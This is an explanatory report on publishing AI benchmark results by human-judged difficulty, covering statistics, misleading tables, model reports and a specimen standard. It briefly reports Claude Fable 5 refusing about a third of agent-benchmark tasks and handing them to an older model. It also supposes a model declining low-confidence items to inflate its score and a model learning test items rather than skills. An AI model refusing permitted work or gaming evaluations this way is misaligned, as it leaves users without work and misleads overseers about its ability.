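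These ratings concern a model's own success, so they don't show how well it can judge what people find hard. But they suggest that developers who label a benchmark with their own model's difficulty ratings shouldn't expect the labels to show where that model fails. The problems all came from one advanced subject, and models may be better at telling a school exercise from a research problem.

Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't help much. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation between a model's repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent ratings that *N* repeated ones are worth is:

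N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten repeated ratings from the same model were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The models were judging answers, but difficulty ratings probably have the same problem. A model that agrees with itself may be repeating one mistake ten times, whereas different people's mistakes tend to cancel out.

The safest use of a model is to extend ratings that people have already made. People rate a random 500 items from a larger benchmark, and the developer uses some of them to choose a model and refine its instructions. The developer then tests the model on the rest, measuring weighted kappa and how many items the model rates too low or too high at each level. If the model agrees with the human labels about as well as another person would, it can rate the remaining items in the benchmark. The model doesn't have to be large. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*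 cites earlier work in which small language models, trained on items of known difficulty, predicted difficulty better than measures such as readability did. The developer should name the exact version of the model and keep using it, because a newer model could move items between rows even if the benchmark hasn't changed.

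## Calculating, presenting and reading the breakdown

Once every item has a difficulty label, the developer has to decide where "easy" ends and "medium" begins. It should record that boundary before running the model. Otherwise it could try several boundaries and publish the most flattering one.

The same goes for deciding which items to leave out. Some benchmark makers keep a question only if few models in a panel can solve it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that a model can't gain from being in such a panel, because its right answers help remove questions and its wrong answers help keep them. A developer that looked for faulty items only among its own model's failures would create the opposite bias, since every item it dropped would raise the model's score.

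### Running the model and filling in the table

A model can answer the same item differently each time, so the developer should run every item several times and average the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates how much this helps if the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across items. With *K* runs, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is (1 + 2/K)/3 of what it would be with one run. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which items happen to be in the test.

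In practice the gain can be smaller. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a small version of Meta's Llama 3 answered 2,000 items ten times each. It got 906 wrong every time and 524 right every time, so repeating those items added nothing. Three runs were enough for reliable item scores.

Running the same items again is no substitute for adding more items. Five runs of 100 items produce 500 answers, but Miller warns against treating them as independent. Model A in the two-model example got 36 of 100 hard items right. Treating 500 such answers as independent would wrongly narrow its 95% confidence interval from 27–46% to 32–40%.

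The developer then counts correct, wrong and declined answers separately, because a wrong answer can mislead a user in a way that a refusal can't. The two-model example counted every failure as an error. If some of model A's failures were refusals, its table might look like this:

| Stratum | Items | People's accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Declined | 95% interval for correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
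| Easy | 600 | 95% | 99.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 97.8–99.5% |
| Medium | 300 | 72% | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 86.1–92.9% |
| Hard | 100 | 31% | 36.0% | 44.0% | 20.0% | 27.3–45.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 90.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 88.0–91.7% |

People's accuracy is measured on the sample of items that the developer had people attempt. The declined column shows that A attempted 80% of the hard items, so it got 45% of those it attempted right (36/80). If the table gave only that 45%, a model could raise its figure by declining any item on which it had low confidence.

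### How precise each row is

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of items. It works well for thousands of items but badly for small strata. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval has zero width when a model gets every item right, as if the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with smaller samples.

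They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the table above uses:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *z* is 1.96. For model A's hard items, *p* is 0.36 and *n* is 100, which gives 0.365 ± 0.092, or about 27% to 46%. With only 25 hard items and the same accuracy, the interval would run from 20% to 55%. If the developer has averaged several runs, it can use the average as *p* and keep *n* as the number of items, which will make the interval slightly too wide, if anything.

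These formulas assume that the items are independent. Many aren't, because benchmark makers often write one template and fill it with different names and numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

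The discount for repeated ratings applies here too. The developer divides the number of items by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of items per source and ρ is the intraclass correlation within a source. Qiu's estimate of ρ was 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. If model A's hard items shared templates in this way, its interval would be 16% to 62%. The problem is much milder for the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where the typical ρ for tasks from the same code repository was 0.034. Miller suggests printing the number of sources next to the number of questions, and a difficulty breakdown would need both numbers in each row.

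### Why the easy row needs the most items

A model that answers all 300 easy items in a benchmark correctly could still have a true error rate of about 1%. At a 1% error rate, it would have a 4.9% chance of a perfect score (0.99^300).

Under the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3/n after *n* items without an error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact requirement for a 1% limit as 299 items. The same calculation gives 2,995 items for 0.1%. The Wilson interval for 300 right answers out of 300 has a higher upper limit, 1.3%, because it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% at each end.

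Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. The calculation then uses the size of the subgroup. Likewise, if 300 of a benchmark's 3,000 items are easy, the benchmark can't show that a model's error rate on easy items is below 1%, however well the model does on the other 2,700.

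So the easy row needs the most items, and it is also where users most need assurance. A hundred hard items are enough to show that model A fails on most of them, which is probably all a buyer needs to know. But a buyer who plans to leave easy tasks unsupervised needs to know whether the model fails on one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and that takes about 3,000 items with no errors, or about 4,700 with one.

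Finding 3,000 distinct easy items with correct answer keys is harder than labelling them. At the pace of the ADeLe raters, three people could rate that many in a combined 90 to 180 hours. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, were badly written or had wrong answers. At that rate, 3,000 items would include about 150 faulty ones, far more than the roughly three mistakes that a model with a true error rate of 0.1% would make.

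Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up 15 such benchmarks by giving all the questions to several leading models and inspecting by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Most of the models they tested still made some real errors on most of the cleaned benchmarks, but those models date from January 2025 or earlier.

Very low error rates can be measured with fewer resources on tasks that a computer can generate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 100,000 variants of each of nine mathematics templates and found that failures cluster on a few inputs. On one template about coloured golf balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

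The researchers' method learns which inputs cause failures, tests those more often, and then corrects for this oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. It also showed that the failure rates of models with accuracies above 99.9% can differ by a factor of up to 2.4. However, it estimates the error rate on one template at a time by searching that template's variants. A benchmark of varied questions, each with its own human difficulty rating, has no such variants to search.

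### Using a curve instead of rows

Dividing items into three rows throws away information. An item just below the boundary counts the same as the easiest item in the test, and the hard row can't borrow any precision from the others. The alternative is a regression, which estimates how the chance of a right answer changes with difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × d

Here *d* is the item's judged difficulty, *a* sets the overall level and *b* is how steeply performance falls. With easy, medium and hard coded as 1, 2 and 3, the best-fitting *b* is about 2.7 for model A and about 0.5 for model B. Each step up in difficulty multiplies A's odds of failing by about 14 and B's by about 1.7. The developer can use finer ratings, such as the average of several raters' scores, and doesn't have to set boundaries between difficulty levels.

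The curve is also easier to get wrong. This version assumes that the step from easy to medium equals the step from medium to hard, and that performance changes smoothly. For model B it predicts 81% on hard items, but the actual figure is 78%. If a model failed on some very easy items, did well on medium ones and failed again on hard ones, the curve would hide that pattern. A regression is therefore better as a supplement to the rows than as a replacement.

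In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more elaborate version, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues analysed the results of 22 leading language models on the GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite benchmarks. They used generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions with a separate term for each item. This term estimates how hard the item was for the models tested, much as in item response theory.

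Their report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on these exact questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for the choice of questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer's tasks differ from the benchmark questions, so a difficulty breakdown should give intervals for generalized accuracy, as the Wilson intervals above do. Mixed models can narrow those intervals, but only if their extra assumptions hold.

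The item estimates can also be compared with the human difficulty labels. According to NIST's summary, GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled their science questions by level, from hard undergraduate to expert. The median difficulty for the 22 models was nearly the same at each level. NIST leaves open whether the labels are poor or whether different questions are difficult for models than for people. The estimates measure difficulty for models, so they can't replace human labels, but a developer could add judged difficulty to the same regression to see how much of the variation in difficulty between items the labels explain.

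For very small samples, the UK AI Security Institute offers a Bayesian version, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. It uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the results of related groups.

Partial pooling can distort the estimate for hard items. If a benchmark has only ten of them and the developer pools all difficulty levels around one average, the estimate will move towards the model's much higher score on easy items. The regression should include difficulty, so that estimates move towards the trend across levels instead. With so few hard items, the result will also depend noticeably on the starting assumptions, which the developer should publish.

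### Applying the table to a buyer's work

A buyer can turn the table into a forecast by replacing the benchmark's mix of difficulties with its own. Suppose 90% of its tasks are easy, 9% medium and 1% hard. Over 10,000 tasks, the two models in the example would fail this often:

| Stratum | Tasks | Model A failures | Model B failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 9,000 | 90 | 720 |
| Medium | 900 | 90 | 90 |
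| Hard | 100 | 64 | 22 |
| All | 10,000 | 244 | 832 |

Model A should be right 97.6% of the time and model B 91.7%, even though both average 90% on the benchmark. The margins of error are about 0.8 points for A and 2 points for B. The wide interval in A's hard row adds little to its margin because so few of the tasks are hard.

The buyer needs only a rough estimate of its mix of easy and hard tasks. A beats B by 7 points on easy tasks and loses by 42 on hard ones, so A is the better choice for any buyer with more than six easy tasks for every hard one.

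*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar calculation, which weights the results for each subject by how often it appears in usage logs. Logs don't record how hard a task looks, so a buyer would have to rate a sample of its own tasks to find the weights.

A buyer who doesn't know its mix of easy and hard tasks might weight all difficulty levels equally. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defends an even spread across the difficulty scale as the neutral default when the intended use is unknown, and finds that 10 of 25 popular benchmarks were far from such a spread. But equal weights would give model A 75% and model B 87%. That would lead a buyer with mostly routine work to the wrong model, so even a rough guess at the mix is better than equal weights.

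Reweighting won't always change the choice of model. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) scored 15 models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using three different weightings of its 57 subjects. The models' scores changed, but their ranking didn't. Those weights were for subjects, not difficulty levels, and the top model led by about 10 points under all three. A breakdown is most likely to change a decision when two models have similar averages and each is better at a different difficulty level.

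The forecast also assumes that the buyer's easy tasks resemble the benchmark's easy items. An insurer's easy tasks might involve reading scanned forms, while the benchmark's are typed questions. The buyer can test this on a local sample:

1. Draw tasks at random from recent work.
2. Have the staff who will use the model rate them with the developer's rubric, before they see any output.
3. Run the model and have someone check every answer carefully.
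4. Compare the failure rate in each row with the published one.

Model A's table predicts about two failures in 200 easy tasks. If there are eight or more, the buyer shouldn't rely on the table, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the true failure rates were the same, even allowing for uncertainty in the published figure.

For a buyer who has to check 200 answers anyway, the table adds precision. Two failures in 200 tasks are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, whereas the table's 600 easy items narrow that range to between 0.5% and 2.2%. The buyer's own sample is too small to measure a low error rate well, but it can show that the benchmark is a poor guide to the buyer's tasks. The buyer can also use the difficulty ratings to see its mix of easy and hard tasks.

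### How a table of correct figures can mislead

Moving the boundary between two difficulty levels can improve both rows without any change in the model's answers. Suppose five of model A's six failures on easy items are among the 100 items closest to medium. If the developer reclassifies those 100 as medium, the easy row has one failure in 500, so its failure rate drops from 1% to 0.2%. The medium row has 35 failures in 400, so its failure rate drops from 10% to 8.8%. The overall average stays at 90%, so it doesn't show the effect of the move.

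A developer can also dilute a row with trivial items. If model B's developer added 2,400 items such as single-digit sums, and the model got them all right, its failure rate on easy items would fall from 8% to 1.6%. The row would also look more trustworthy, because it would have 3,000 items and a narrow interval. This can happen unintentionally, since a developer that wants 3,000 easy items will be tempted to generate them from templates, and the items that are quickest to generate may also be the easiest for models. A reader can spot some of this by checking the number of sources or looking at examples from each row.

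In other cases the rows differ in something besides difficulty. NIST found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for models than its physics and biology questions. A model might fail on 20% of chemistry questions and 5% of biology questions, whatever their difficulty. If chemistry makes up a fifth of the easy row and four-fifths of the hard row, and biology makes up the rest, the table will show failure rates of 8% and 17%. That gap would look like an effect of difficulty, but it would come entirely from the hard row's larger share of chemistry questions.

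Format can have a similar effect. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70%, so a hard row full of such questions looks easier than one with open questions. The remedy for both is to compare easy and hard items within the same subject and format, or to include those factors in the regression.

Conversely, a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for a difference in subject. In Qiu's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the typical ρ for tasks from the same repository fell from 0.034 to 0.012 after he accounted for how hard the tasks were for other models, so much of the apparent difference between repositories was a difference in difficulty.

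Finally, a report with many rows will contain some striking results by chance, and a company could use any of them in its marketing. Twenty benchmarks with three rows each give 60 comparisons between two models. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, about three would still be significant at the usual 5% level, and there would be a 95% chance of at least one.

Researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, compared 78 pairs of systems. At a significance threshold of 1%, 55 pairs differed, and 48 still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language because each language has only about 26 items. Two systems that disagreed on a quarter of those items would need to be 34 points apart for the test to detect the difference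 reliably.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main tests in a similar way and labelled the rest exploratory. A buyer can more simply decide which row matters before opening the report. Someone who cares about routine work and looks only at the easy row is making one comparison, and the 7-point gap there between models A and B, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points, is far too large to be due to chance.

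## Deciding what a reporting standard should require

Buyers can look up a model's accuracy on easy items only if the developer has published it. Some recent model reports split a few results by difficulty, but their definitions of difficulty differ, and most results are still averages. A standard would have to specify a definition and how much developers must publish, from an interval around each average to the model's result on every item.

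### Current model reports

Anthropic splits one benchmark by whether people could solve the problems. In BioMysteryBench, a model analyses raw biological data to answer questions such as which virus infected a sample. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the problems that independent experts solved have a separate score from those that nobody has solved. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic upgraded both in November, as it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

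| Model | Problems experts solved | Problems no expert solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.4% | 51.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 44.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 32.9% |

An average would hide some of the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Sonnet 5 by 1.2 points on the problems experts solved and lost to it by 10.6 points on the others. If those figures are accurate, Sol is the better choice only for someone with at least about nine solvable problems for every unsolved one. But the capabilities chapter doesn't give the number of problems in either group, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals, and the 1.2-point lead could easily be chance. The solvable group can also include hard problems, since one that takes a specialist all day still counts as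 solvable.

OfficeQA, which tests whether models can find and calculate figures from old US Treasury bulletins, has a harder subset of 133 questions. Fable 5.1 scored 80.2% on the whole test and 69.0% on the subset. Because the whole test includes the subset, this gap is smaller than the gap between the harder questions and the rest. If the subset were half the test, for example, Fable would have scored 91.4% on the other half. Anthropic doesn't report how many questions the full test has or why the subset is considered harder.

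Elsewhere the company writes that Opus 5's performance drops off more often on mid-difficulty tasks in FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 very long engineering tasks, while Fable 5.1's holds up as difficulty increases. It doesn't define difficulty there or give figures by level, so readers can't check the claim.

Most of the other results in the chapter are averages, some over very varied material. Fable's 94.0% on one multilingual test is an average across 42 languages, from French to Yoruba. A few results have a different kind of breakdown. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and web tasks, Fable succeeded at least once in three attempts on 81.5% of tasks and all three times on 73.1%, so it never solved about 20 tasks and solved only about nine inconsistently. The two percentages don't show whether those 20 tasks look hard to people, which a buyer would want to know.

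OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports in its opening lines a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the research-level tier. This is in effect the row for the hardest problems in a difficulty table. It makes a good headline but is of little use to a buyer with routine work.

OpenAI used average scores to compare the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra led by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable's published results leave out nine tasks that involved a fallback model. If those nine were harder or easier than the rest, leaving them out changed the comparison.

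OpenAI and Google also publish long safety documents, but much of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is organized by type of risk, such as biology and cybersecurity. Someone choosing a model for routine office work is unlikely to look there first. A standard should therefore require the breakdown wherever the developer publishes the average score, rather than in one type of document.

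### Missing test settings

Many published results lack information more basic than accuracy by difficulty. Reuel and colleagues built a tool that monitors 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outside tester had both published a result, the outside testers had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

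For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A gap of a few points between the accuracy two developers report on easy questions could therefore come from how they ran the test.

OfficeQA shows how large that effect can be. On the harder subset, Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic supplied the documents as text. Databricks, which made the benchmark, measured 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, which had to read them as images. That 9-point gap is nearly as large as the 11-point gap between Fable 5.1's scores on the full test and the harder subset.

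Reuel and colleagues also warn that developers haven't widely adopted earlier documentation schemes, which require people to fill in forms by hand and repeat work they have already done. Their tool instead extracts what it can from existing records and files each score under a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. Each difficulty level could be treated as a part of the benchmark. But someone would still have to pay for the difficulty ratings, because the tool can only extract labels that already exist.

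### Four possible requirements

| Requirement | What a reader can do with it | Burden on the developer | How to game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages with intervals | See whether two averages differ by more than chance | A short calculation | Count repeated runs as extra items |
| Easy, medium and hard table | Forecast failures on a known mix of tasks | Tens of hours of human work per benchmark | Move a boundary or add trivial items |
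| Profile over several kinds of demand | See what sort of item the model fails on | A separate set of ratings for each demand | Advertise the best of many scores |
| Item-level results | Check the developer's summary or make a new one | Storage, and permission to publish | Release the best of several runs |

Adding intervals is the easiest improvement. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page of independent test results, most scores already have a ± figure. One score is 100.00% ± 0.00. If the ± figure is a margin of error, this is the zero-width interval that Bowyer and colleagues warn against.

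A developer can also make an interval too narrow by treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, with ten attempts at each, and Anthropic puts the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points. Treating all 700 attempts as independent would have given 1.9 points. Even a correct interval wouldn't help anyone choose between models A and B in the two-model example, since both average 90% and have the same interval.

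A table with easy, medium and hard rows would separate them. Having three people rate every item in a 500-item benchmark and five people attempt a sample of 90 would take 53 to 68 hours and cost about $2,700 to $3,400 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier.

The standard would have to settle whether "easy" means the same thing on every benchmark. If developers divide each benchmark into thirds by difficulty, every row will have enough items, but "easy" will mean little on a test like FrontierMath. If they use a shared rubric, "easy" will mean the same thing across benchmarks, but some rows will be empty. An empty easy row is still useful because it shows buyers that the benchmark offers no evidence about routine work.

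A more serious problem is that many current benchmarks are too small to split into three rows. At least 16 of the benchmarks in Anthropic's capabilities chapter have fewer than 300 tasks, and ten have 108 or fewer. A benchmark the size of FrontierSWE would have about 11 tasks per row. If a model passed 6 of the 11, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 28% to 79%.

A profile over several demands makes this worse. ADeLe's 18 scales have six levels each, so a full profile could contain 108 accuracy figures. With so many, some would differ by chance even between two equally good models, and each developer could advertise the ones in its favour. The figures are also hard to interpret, because items that need a lot of reasoning often need specialist knowledge as well. A fall in accuracy on the reasoning scale may therefore be due to the knowledge the items require, or the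 reverse.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, calls for releasing each item's content, the test conditions, the model's responses and the scores whenever law and ethics allow. On the burden of doing so, it argues that every benchmark run already produces these data and that evaluators routinely discard them once they have the average.

The researchers built OpenEval to show that such releases are feasible. It archives more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each item has about 67 responses on average, but the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. The common format stores the original item separately from the prompt the model received, so a reader can tell whether two testers asked the same question in different ways.

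Turning item-level results into a difficulty table also requires human difficulty labels, which few buyers would supply. The rest would rely on researchers for the labels or go back to looking at average accuracy.

The developer can also choose which run to release. On about two-thirds of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, any given model succeeds either nearly always or hardly ever. If it solved each of the other 23 or so tasks half the time, and its results on the first group never varied, its best score from five runs would on average be about 4 points above its true score. A standard should require developers to fix the number of runs in advance and release all of them.

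The best standard would probably require developers to release item-level scores with human difficulty labels for every benchmark, and to add a three-row table with intervals where the benchmark is large enough. The item-level file would discourage developers from manipulating the table, because anyone could move the boundary between easy and medium and see whether the result holds. Researchers could also add other ratings to the file and build profiles from it, so the standard needn't require profiles.

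### Objections

Benchmark makers are likely to resist releasing items, because the questions can end up in training data. A model can also find the answers through web search. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with search tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model check the transcripts for answers taken from such sites, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

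Test questions can leak before anyone publishes a result. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because a retention requirement would have exposed its private questions. The foundation later reported verified scores for Fable 5.1.

Developers can avoid most of the added risk by releasing an ID, a difficulty label and a score for each item, without the text. They should also withhold the model's responses, since a correct response reveals the answer to a private question. Without the text, outsiders can't look for faulty items or judge whether the items labeled easy are easy. An independent auditor with access to the text could do both, and the benchmark's makers could publish a few retired questions from each difficulty level. For benchmarks that are already public, releasing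 the scores for each item reveals no new questions.

One scale can't capture everything that makes a task hard, and difficulty isn't always the most useful way to split the results. On Chartography, a set of 100 tasks about specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could run code and crop the image. The charts were just as hard for people in both cases. A buyer who needs charts read would learn more from those two numbers than from three difficulty rows. So a standard should let developers add whichever breakdown matters most for a benchmark, but still require the difficulty table, because developers who can replace it will choose the most flattering breakdown.

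Developers might also train their models on the easy items. If that made models more reliable on easy work, it would be one of the best results the requirement could have. Publicity now goes to scores like the 98% on FrontierMath's top tier, so developers have little commercial reason to fix the last 1% of errors on simple tasks.

A model's test score could improve without the skill it measures improving. An evaluator can check for this by writing new easy items to the same rubric and keeping them private. If the model fails 1 of 600 published items and 12 of 600 new ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 1 in 300 comparisons, so the result would suggest that the model had learned the published items rather than the skill.

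Difficulty labels also go out of date, though probably more slowly than benchmarks do. A sum that looks easy to people today will look easy in five years. The position paper on item-level data gives RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text, as an example of an outdated benchmark. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024. Updating its difficulty labels wouldn't have fixed this. If labels do go out of date, for example because a new tool makes a task trivial, re-rating a sample would reveal it. Three people could rate 100 items in a combined three to six hours.

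Setting a standard is hardest for open-ended tasks and tasks for AI agents, where people can dispute what counts as correct. Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark marks each piece of legal work against a list of 23 to 194 criteria. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria but met all of them on only 19.1% of the tasks. A model with an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all of them on 63% of the tasks with the shortest lists and 2% of those with the longest. If a table counts only tasks on which a model met every criterion, it could therefore show accuracy falling from easy to hard only because the harder tasks had longer lists.

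Scores also depend on the grader. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a test of research reports, changing the model that marks the answers can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of systems stays the same. Scores within one table are still comparable if the same model graded them all, but scores from two developers' tables may not be.

Time bands have weaknesses, but they are the best available difficulty labels for many agent tasks. Where even a skilled person can't say how long a task should take, a developer should be able to write "not rated" and give the reason. The developer can still report a score for each item, since that requires no agreement about difficulty. For a benchmark with 34 tasks, a list of 34 labelled results is more informative than any summary by difficulty level.

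### A specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration, not part of any existing standard. It requires the table only for benchmarks with at least 300 items. With 100 items in each row, a perfect score on the easy items is still compatible with an error rate of 3.7%. That is too imprecise to justify unsupervised work but precise enough to identify a model that often fails on easy items. A standards body concerned mainly with very reliable models would set a much higher threshold.

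The clause also covers safeguards and substitute models. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks in a command-line environment, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although both are the same underlying model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam and handed them to an older model partway through. A score that combines the two models' work doesn't measure the performance of either model alone.

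> **Illustrative clause: accuracy by human-judged difficulty**
>
> 1. A developer that publishes a model's average score on a benchmark must publish the information below next to the score, or link to it there.
> 2. Before running the model, the developer must record the difficulty rubric, the people whose judgment it represents, the boundaries between levels, the number of runs, and any items it will leave out, with reasons.
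> 3. At least three of those people must independently rate every item, or a random sample of at least 500. If a model rates the rest, the developer must name its version and report how well it agrees with the human ratings. The developer must also report how well the human raters agree with each other.
> 4. For a benchmark with 300 or more items, the developer must report the following separately for easy, medium and hard items: the number of items and of independent sources; the accuracy of people who attempted a sample; the shares of items that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined; and a 95% confidence interval for the share correct. It must show a level with no items as empty.
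> 5. For every benchmark, the developer must release a file that gives each item's code, difficulty label and result in every run, and identifies results to which another model contributed. The developer may withhold the text of private items if it gives an independent auditor access to them.
> 6. The developer must state the model version, safeguards, tools, reasoning effort, prompt and grading method, and keep them the same for all levels.
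> 7. Where people can't judge difficulty consistently, the developer may replace the labels and the breakdown in paragraph 4 with "not rated" and an explanation. Paragraphs 5 and 6 still apply.
> 8. The developer must date the labels and have people re-rate a random sample of 100 items every two years for as long as it publishes new scores on the benchmark. If the labels have changed materially, it must issue a new version and keep the old one available.

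## Whether regulators and buyers would use the breakdown

Neither US nor EU law requires developers to report accuracy by human-judged difficulty. Some existing rules and guidance call for information that a difficulty breakdown could supply, such as the circumstances in which a system becomes less accurate. The EU's rules apply to companies that build certain AI systems and models, the US purchasing rules apply to federal agencies, and the most detailed guidance on testing is voluntary.

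### Voluntary guidance on testing

On January 30, 2026, NIST released a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period closed on March 31, and NIST's list of announcements included no final version by late November.

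The draft guide comes closest to the proposal where it recommends that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". A developer that considered this but reported only aggregate statistics would still be following the guide.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes that line. In it, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to cover reliability as well as accuracy. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Their overall measure of reliability combined whether a model behaves the same way each time, whether it performs as well after small changes such as a reworded request, and whether it can predict when it is likely to fail.

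One of their arguments supports a difficulty breakdown. Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one always on the same identifiable tasks and the other on different tasks each time. A buyer can work around the first model's failures by giving those tasks to a person, and difficulty labels are one way to identify them in advance. But accuracy by difficulty doesn't distinguish the two models. A model that always fails the same 10 of 100 hard items and a model that fails each of the 100 a tenth of the time both average 90%. The buyer would also need to see how results varied between runs, which is why the researchers run each task five times.

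The Princeton researchers mention difficulty only to note that many of their reliability measures take it into account. They want reports to give separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. NIST could accept all their recommendations without asking for accuracy on easy tasks.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published its own guidance, *Best Practice*. The network's members come from the EU and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and is for independent testers. These testers assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

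The network does discuss difficulty, but as something to consider when choosing a benchmark. It advises testers to record a benchmark's intended difficulty and check that its range suits the purpose, because a test that is too easy or too hard doesn't help compare models. This makes sense for ranking leading models, but it could make the breakdown's easy row harder to fill. A tester who drops a benchmark because every leading model scores above 99% loses a good source of easy items.

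The network writes that average accuracy is useful for headline comparisons but isn't enough on its own, so it asks testers to keep full records of what the model was asked and how it answered. It also wants scores to come with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. It doesn't ask for results by difficulty, and its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results.

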